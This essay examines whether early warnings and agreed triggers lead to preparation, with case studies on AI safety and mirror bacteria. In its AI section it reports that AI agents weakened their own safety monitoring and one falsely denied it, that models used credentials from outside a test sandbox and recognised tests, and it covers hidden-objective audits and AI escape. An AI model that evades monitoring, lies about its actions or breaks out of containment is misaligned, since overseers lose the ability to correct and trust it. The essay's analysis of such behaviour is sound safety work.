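Warning shots sometimes lead to better preparation. The sinking of the *Titanic* led to an international treaty on lifeboats and other safety measures. Taiwan prepared for border controls and quarantine after SARS, and South Korea changed its laws after MERS so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. Such changes may help explain why countries with earlier outbreaks of either disease did better early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

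Governments also ignore warning shots, which seem to work best on the people who experience them directly. The 2026 Ebola outbreak involves the Bundibugyo virus, which scientists first identified in Uganda in 2007 and which caused another outbreak in Congo in 2012. There was still no vaccine or treatment for it when the new outbreak began. Frieden explained in 2022 that companies have no market for a vaccine against a disease that isn't making people ill, so governments have to pay. British officials had a warning from South Korea's experience with MERS, but never wrote the briefing paper they had planned about it.

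Waiting for an incident does not prevent false alarms, because people can also draw the wrong lesson from one and overreact. The swine flu campaign of 1976 and the smallpox programme of 2003 both followed real incidents.

The first disaster may also be too large to serve as a warning. If disasters ten times as severe are a fifth as common, then one in five disasters large enough to alarm people will be at least ten times larger than needed to do so. If disasters ten times as severe are a hundredth as common, that share falls to one in a hundred. Waiting for a warning is therefore much riskier for dangers such as epidemics, whose probability falls only slowly as they become more severe.

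Someone who expects a warning shot still has a reason to prepare. The discovery of the ozone hole led to a treaty because scientists already had a theory to explain it and diplomats already had a framework for negotiation. If early work takes few resources, one good use for it is to prepare people to act when a warning comes.

### Agreeing on a trigger beforehand

Governments can also take a middle course, by deciding in advance what evidence will lead to what action. They spend a little now on monitoring and a plan, and most of the money only if the evidence appears. In the earlier example, suppose that $0.5 billion spent this way would raise the chance of action from 80% to 95% and reduce the harm suffered before action from $5 billion to $2 billion. The expected cost would be

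$0.5 billion + 0.1 × (0.95 × $6 billion + 0.05 × $100 billion) = $1.6 billion

This is cheaper than either full precautions now, at $2 billion, or simply waiting, at $2.7 billion.

Asteroid monitoring already uses a threshold agreed in advance. Astronomers agreed to issue an international warning for any object wider than about 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. When the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold, nobody had to argue about whether to issue the warning. But the warning committed governments to very little, and it would be harder to agree on a trigger for an expensive deflection mission.

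A vague trigger makes it easier to find excuses not to act. In the 1970s DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. When three senators reminded the company of this promise, it replied in early March 1988 that the evidence did not yet justify stopping. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase out the gases. The promise gave the senators a way to press DuPont, but the company still decided whether the evidence was good enough.

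A trigger can also be precise but badly chosen. In 2017 the World Bank launched bonds that would pay poor countries during an epidemic that met certain conditions. For Ebola, one condition was at least 20 deaths in a second country. The Ebola outbreak that began in Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few of the deaths were in other countries. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in the spring of 2020, after the virus had spread around the world.

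The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement would rely on another trigger, the WHO's declaration of a pandemic emergency. After a declaration, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their output of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation. Governments accepted this outline in 2025 but have struggled with the details, because a trigger is only useful if somebody agrees to give up something of value when it is reached.

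The right threshold for acting depends on how fast the danger grows. Suppose an outbreak doubles every three days and a government needs 30 days to respond. Cases will double ten times in that time, so 100 cases will become about 100,000. The threshold therefore has to be very low, which means more false alarms. Governments can limit the harm from false alarms by starting with steps that are easy to reverse, such as more testing. With ozone depletion, a month's delay made almost no difference, so governments could wait for better evidence.

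Agreed triggers work only when a danger gives a measurable signal before the catastrophe and leaves enough time to respond. Nobody could have learned from a small ignition of the atmosphere before the first atomic test, for example. When either condition is missing, the trigger has to be a research result. Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million on the chance of ignition was a trigger of this kind, but the physicists' paper gave no probability to compare with it.

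## How have early warnings about AI and mirror bacteria fared?

In 2015 nobody could measure the danger of the AI systems that worried people, because those systems did not exist. That year Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attended an effective altruism conference. He knew the movement for its work on malaria nets and farm animals, but most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI. He warned in an article that speculation about a nonexistent technology was diverting a movement that could do great good for poor people and animals. He withdrew the criticism in 2026. By then he worked for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which funds a good deal of AI safety work.

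### What Matthews changed his mind about

Matthews had been doubtful partly because mainstream institutions were silent. If AI was about to transform the world, he thought, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists did, and banks and insurers would be preparing for the shock. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he had assumed, or have less reason to attempt it. Even most computer scientists did not foresee how much deep learning would advance.

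The silence was still some evidence against the idea. Suppose mainstream institutions would raise the alarm in half of the cases where a technology was about to change the world, and in 2% of the cases where it wasn't. Their silence would multiply the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.51, lowering a 10% probability to about 5%. Matthews had to assume that such institutions hardly ever miss anything in order to dismiss the idea altogether.

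He had also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were testing them, but an AI that could outsmart people required too many leaps of imagination. He still thinks that long chains of abstract reasoning often mislead people, but he says they worked "shockingly well" in this case.

In his retraction, Matthews regrets refusing to consider that AI might be hugely important, but he does not claim that the people he met were right about its dangers. They disagreed with one another then and still do.

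Matthews does now trust their forecasts much more. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford predicted the course of AI in 2025 very accurately, though they underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and actual investment was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion. But Matthews picked these forecasters after seeing how they had done, and predicting investment two years ahead is different from predicting a catastrophe.

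### Importance, control and usefulness

People who worked on AI safety in 2015 believed that AI would matter greatly, that humans could lose control of it, and that early work would make losing control less likely. They could have been right about AI's importance and still wrong about the danger or about whether early work would help.

Their case that AI would be important is now very strong. Companies are spending $650 billion a year on it, which they wouldn't do if they expected it to be trivial. The most dramatic forecasts remain unproven, though. Matthews doubts that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, or that it will soon run robot factories in the desert.

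The number of people worried about losing control of AI in 2015 was poor evidence of the risk, since, as Garfinkel argued, people tend to worry most about dangers nobody has managed to study. Researchers can now examine how AI systems actually behave. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the agents might merely have been too persistent in their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

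Test results are harder to interpret, because good behaviour is less reassuring if the model can recognise the test. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain them, and recorded how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had done so in 39% of scenarios and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

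In 2015, the idea that AI systems would get around their operators' controls was only a hypothesis. These results show that AI systems sometimes do, but not that any system had a lasting goal of its own, could have resisted being switched off, or could have caused a catastrophe. In the OpenAI cases, people noticed the behaviour and could still respond. OpenAI also can't estimate from two cases how often agents behave this way, because it would need to count the times agents left the monitoring alone.

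### What lasted and what didn't

The most visible legacy of the early work is what the people around it went on to do. Chris Olah, who worked on AI at Google in 2015, more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute, and later co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then writing a philosophy thesis, now shapes the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, later founded Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely without being sure of their motives. Others from the same circles helped staff government AI safety institutes, independent testing groups and programmes that train new researchers.

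This fits Ord's advice that early work should build general capacity. Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to AI safety full-time in 2015, so the movement probably contributed to their later work mainly by interesting them in the subject. But they are success stories, and nobody seems to have counted the people who changed careers and achieved little.

Interpretability has also produced usable tools. In a 2025 exercise, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The result supports interpretability only modestly, because one of the successful teams had no access to the main interpretability tool and searched the training data instead. The researchers had also planted the objective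 themselves, and a fault that arose by accident might be harder to find.

Some early assumptions held up less well. In much of the early discussion, people assumed that researchers would keep a powerful AI in a "box", sealed off from the internet, and debated whether it could escape. Companies instead connected fairly weak models to the internet and sold access to them. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay about forecasting mistakes, lists this as something people could have predicted. If they had, they could have started work sooner on industry-wide safety tests, with an agreed slowdown if a model failed.

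A few people predicted that firms would keep releasing more capable AI systems. One commenter on the essay cited two works, from 2015 and 2018, which argued that firms would have a financial incentive to do so. An AI would have little need to escape if its makers were going to release it anyway. Another commenter had bought the book containing the 2018 argument but never noticed it, because it was in chapter 22.

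Sealed systems are now partly back in use. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said it now trains such models without a live connection. The early work on boxing may help during training, though it was a poor guide to how companies would sell their products.

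The essay also describes how many people who worried about AI misjudged the public. They were unprepared for ChatGPT, which showed millions of users how fast the technology was improving and made politicians more willing to listen. A commenter called this kind of mistake "sleepwalk bias", the habit of assuming that others will ignore an approaching danger.

### Would companies have done the work anyway?

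Sceptics accept that AI turned out to be important but doubt that early safety work changed much. They argue that AI companies had commercial reasons to study what happens inside their models, because they need reliable products and their customers would rather not depend on a system that nobody understands. The public already knew about the idea of hostile machines from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984). Governments that set up AI safety institutes often talk more about fake pornography and lost jobs than about extinction.

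Defenders reply that the work is more useful because it started sooner, and that many people accepted lower pay to do it before companies showed much interest. They also point out that interpretability research is concentrated at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If commercial pressure were enough to produce it, other companies under the same pressure should have done about as much. This suggests that commercial pressure wasn't enough, but Anthropic and DeepMind might differ from their competitors in other ways, such as how much basic research they do.

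Neither side can point to a disaster that early work prevented. Defenders of that work say this is because AI has not yet been powerful enough to cause one. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence so far concerns intermediate results, such as trained researchers and better tests, not lives saved.

### Did worried people speed AI up?

A more damaging charge is that the people who feared AI helped build it. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, gives two main examples. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They meant it to make AI follow human wishes, but it also turned erratic text generators into assistants that companies could sell. People from the same movement also helped discover scaling laws, which predict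 how much a language model will improve with more data and computing power. Investors could then spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a larger model with some confidence that it would work.

Amodei also pushed for speed, according to the journalist Karen Hao, whom henryaj quotes. While at OpenAI, he wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer to train one language model, although many colleagues were sceptical and some preferred to scale up gradually. He then left to co-found Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. By 2026 a Chinese company had released an open model that was reportedly almost as good as one of Anthropic's best, at a fraction of the price. henryaj thinks the Americans who justified their haste by the need to stay ahead of China may have started the race themselves.

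The usual reply is that somebody else would soon have made the same discoveries, and henryaj concedes that nobody knows. Large technology companies had the necessary chips and researchers, and human feedback is a fairly natural way to improve a chatbot. But it matters whether "soon" means six months or five years.

Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by half a percentage point. If worried people brought powerful AI forward by two years, their safety work would have to lower the probability by at least one point in other ways to offset this. Nobody has a good estimate of either figure. The charge is therefore unproven, but it is serious enough that a list of useful safety research can't settle whether the early work did more good than harm. The charge also has little bearing on safety work today, because stopping now wouldn't undo the earlier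 acceleration.

Matthews originally complained that concern about AI diverted money from the poor. Anthropic's seven co-founders have since pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which by one estimate would come to about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times the total Coefficient Giving has ever paid out. If much of that goes to global health, the focus on AI will have raised far more for causes such as malaria nets than it diverted from them. But the founders may not fulfill their pledge, nobody planned this result in 2015, and the money comes from the same AI race that critics deplore.

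### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

The people who warned about mirror bacteria had wanted to make them. Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but you can't turn one around to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Louis Pasteur discovered it in the 1840s, when he saw under a microscope that some crystals from wine-making leaned to the left and others to the right.

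Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, but life nearly always uses only one. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Handedness affects how molecules fit together, just as a left hand does not fit properly into a right-hand glove. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with the handedness of all these molecules reversed.

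Immune cells detect bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He then realized that the earlier steps, in which immune cells detect and capture bacteria before the body makes many antibodies, depend on the handedness of the bacteria's molecules. Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that Hand now calls the lack of early detection "an incredibly dangerous circumstance".

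Animals and plants might be vulnerable for the same reason, and the viruses and microbes that control ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack mirror bacteria. Most antibiotics are also handed, so only a few would work against them. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people but could not protect every other species at risk.

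The individual mirror molecules that chemists already make are much less worrying, because they can't reproduce. Some could be useful as drugs, since the body's enzymes break them down slowly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and the risks of self-replicating mirror organisms as extraordinarily high.

### From a funding proposal to a warning

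Chemists at Purdue University pointed out the danger in 1992, after another group made the first mirror-image protein. Hardly anyone followed this up, because making a whole mirror-image organism seemed so remote. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria as one of the best. John Glass, who was there, recalls that everybody thought the idea was "cool" and that nobody in the room was an expert on immunity or infectious disease. The foundation awarded two grants that year totaling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

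Someone on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team suggested looking into mirror life, and in 2019 the organisation began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to work on biosecurity, including this question. Esvelt grew worried and took his concerns to the microbiologist David Relman in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists in the same hope, but none could reassure him.

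A larger group, including Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the 2019 grants, then tried to prove the idea wrong. By early 2024 Glass had also become concerned, and felt ill at the thought that 20 years of his work might have contributed to the danger. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism*.

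The effect of early funding is easier to trace for mirror bacteria than for AI. A donor paid someone to examine a danger that biologists had neglected for almost 30 years, and within about five years several of the people best placed to create mirror bacteria had changed their minds. They were giving up research that had excited them, which makes their alarm more credible than that of people with nothing to lose. But the donor also helps to pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises much of the debate, so these people's judgments are not wholly independent of one another.

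### The limits so far

The response has mostly consisted of meetings and declarations. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent the creation of mirror life. At a conference in Paris that June, Margaret Buckingham, who chairs the ethics committee of the Institut Pasteur, said that research to create it "should not be pursued". Scientists met again in Manchester in September. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and funders including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation have said they won't pay for research leading to a mirror microbe.

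The United States went further in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* banned federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. A footnote specifies that this includes creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy leaves large gaps. It does not forbid privately funded research, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such work would require new legislation. It also does not restrict most purely computational research. RAND recommends working closely with China, because a mirror organism made anywhere could endanger everyone. The policy may make this cooperation harder, since it bars federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern".

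Still, the restrictions are arriving early. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that the creation of mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to create it. But the Harvard geneticist George Church has said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start creating it from published work.

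### Disagreement about the danger

Some biologists think the warning is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). He later placed them at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, but he also wants more study because so much is unknown.

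The chemistry also leaves the danger from mirror bacteria uncertain. Bacteria carry sugar chains called glycans, which occur in both left- and right-handed forms in nature, and immune systems can recognise both. A mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune reaction than tests on mirror proteins alone would suggest. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, says in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that nobody knows whether such organisms would be viable outside tightly controlled conditions.

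Esvelt replies that nobody has yet made a serious case against the central claim, and that the main uncertainty is which kind of mirror bacterium would be worst. This view is too confident. Failed attempts to refute the claim in discussion are some evidence for it, particularly when the people trying hoped to succeed, but nobody can test it directly without making mirror bacteria.

### Where should researchers stop?

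Few people now argue for making a mirror organism. It is harder to decide how much of the research leading up to one to restrict, and the debate centres on ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, because she thinks the remaining steps to an organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China studies mirror molecules, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they could greatly speed up drug discovery.

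Zhu (2025) thinks a mirror organism is far beyond present science. His group had been trying since 2016 to make a highly simplified mirror ribosome and was still years from success. He argues that if such a distant possibility justified a moratorium on basic research, the same reasoning would justify restrictions throughout biology, physics and computer science. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* reports that Sven Klussmann, a biochemist and drug-company founder, also warns against restricting research too early. Both men know the field well and have a professional interest in avoiding restrictions on it.

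A rough calculation shows why people who agree about the danger can disagree about ribosomes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that mirror bacteria would do as much harm as COVID-19 did to the United States, about $16 trillion on the estimate Lander cited. Suppose also that someone has a 20% chance of making them if there are no limits, and that a ban on creating the organisms themselves would cut this to 10%. The ban's expected benefit is

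0.01 × 0.10 × $16 trillion = $16 billion

and it costs very little, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. If a further ban on mirror ribosomes cut the chance from 10% to 5%, it would add $8 billion. That would be a poor bargain if the ribosomes would have led to a few important drugs. Esvelt would reject the calculation, because he thinks the possible loss is the entire future of humanity, and on that view almost any delay to new drugs is worth accepting.

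Zhu proposes instead to keep updating the rules as knowledge grows, with a checkpoint when someone first assembles a non-mirror cell that can reproduce itself. He expects this to happen well before anyone can make a mirror version, which would leave time to act. The trigger is sensible because it is specific and observable. RAND doubts that this approach would protect much, because there are few reliable warning signs and it might already be too late for containment when the first experiment succeeds.

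The checkpoint works only if progress on mirror molecules remains slow. Glass says that before the warning, chemists did not know how far synthetic biologists had got with artificial cells, and biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. If the two fields advance together, the interval Zhu is counting on could be short. Governments could reduce this risk by monitoring both fields and agreeing in advance on what they would do at the checkpoint.

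Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation GESDA, prefers a few clear, narrow red lines to a broad framework that tries to anticipate every danger (*Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). A ban on making self-replicating mirror organisms would be one such line, and it has wide support. The case for restricting mirror ribosomes is weaker for now, and will depend on how close researchers come to making them and how useful the resulting drugs look.

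### A cleaner test of early action

Mirror bacteria are a better test than AI of whether an early warning can change what people do. AI companies kept building more powerful systems while researchers worked on making them safe, and some people did both, so it is hard to separate the good they did from the harm. Scientists can still stop before anyone creates mirror bacteria. The biologists who met at Asilomar also showed restraint, but they already had the technique that worried them.

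Giving up mirror life would also be a smaller sacrifice. Stopping AI development would mean giving up products people already use, whereas WHO sees few foreseeable benefits from mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. Success is also fairly easy to describe: nobody makes a mirror organism, while research on useful mirror molecules continues.

If scientists succeed in keeping mirror bacteria from being created, however, the warning will remain untested. They may not have prevented anything yet, because the projects of 2019 were decades from success and might have failed anyway. So far the scientists have given up only an early ambition. It will be much harder to keep refraining if a company gets close to a working mirror ribosome and has a valuable drug to make with it.
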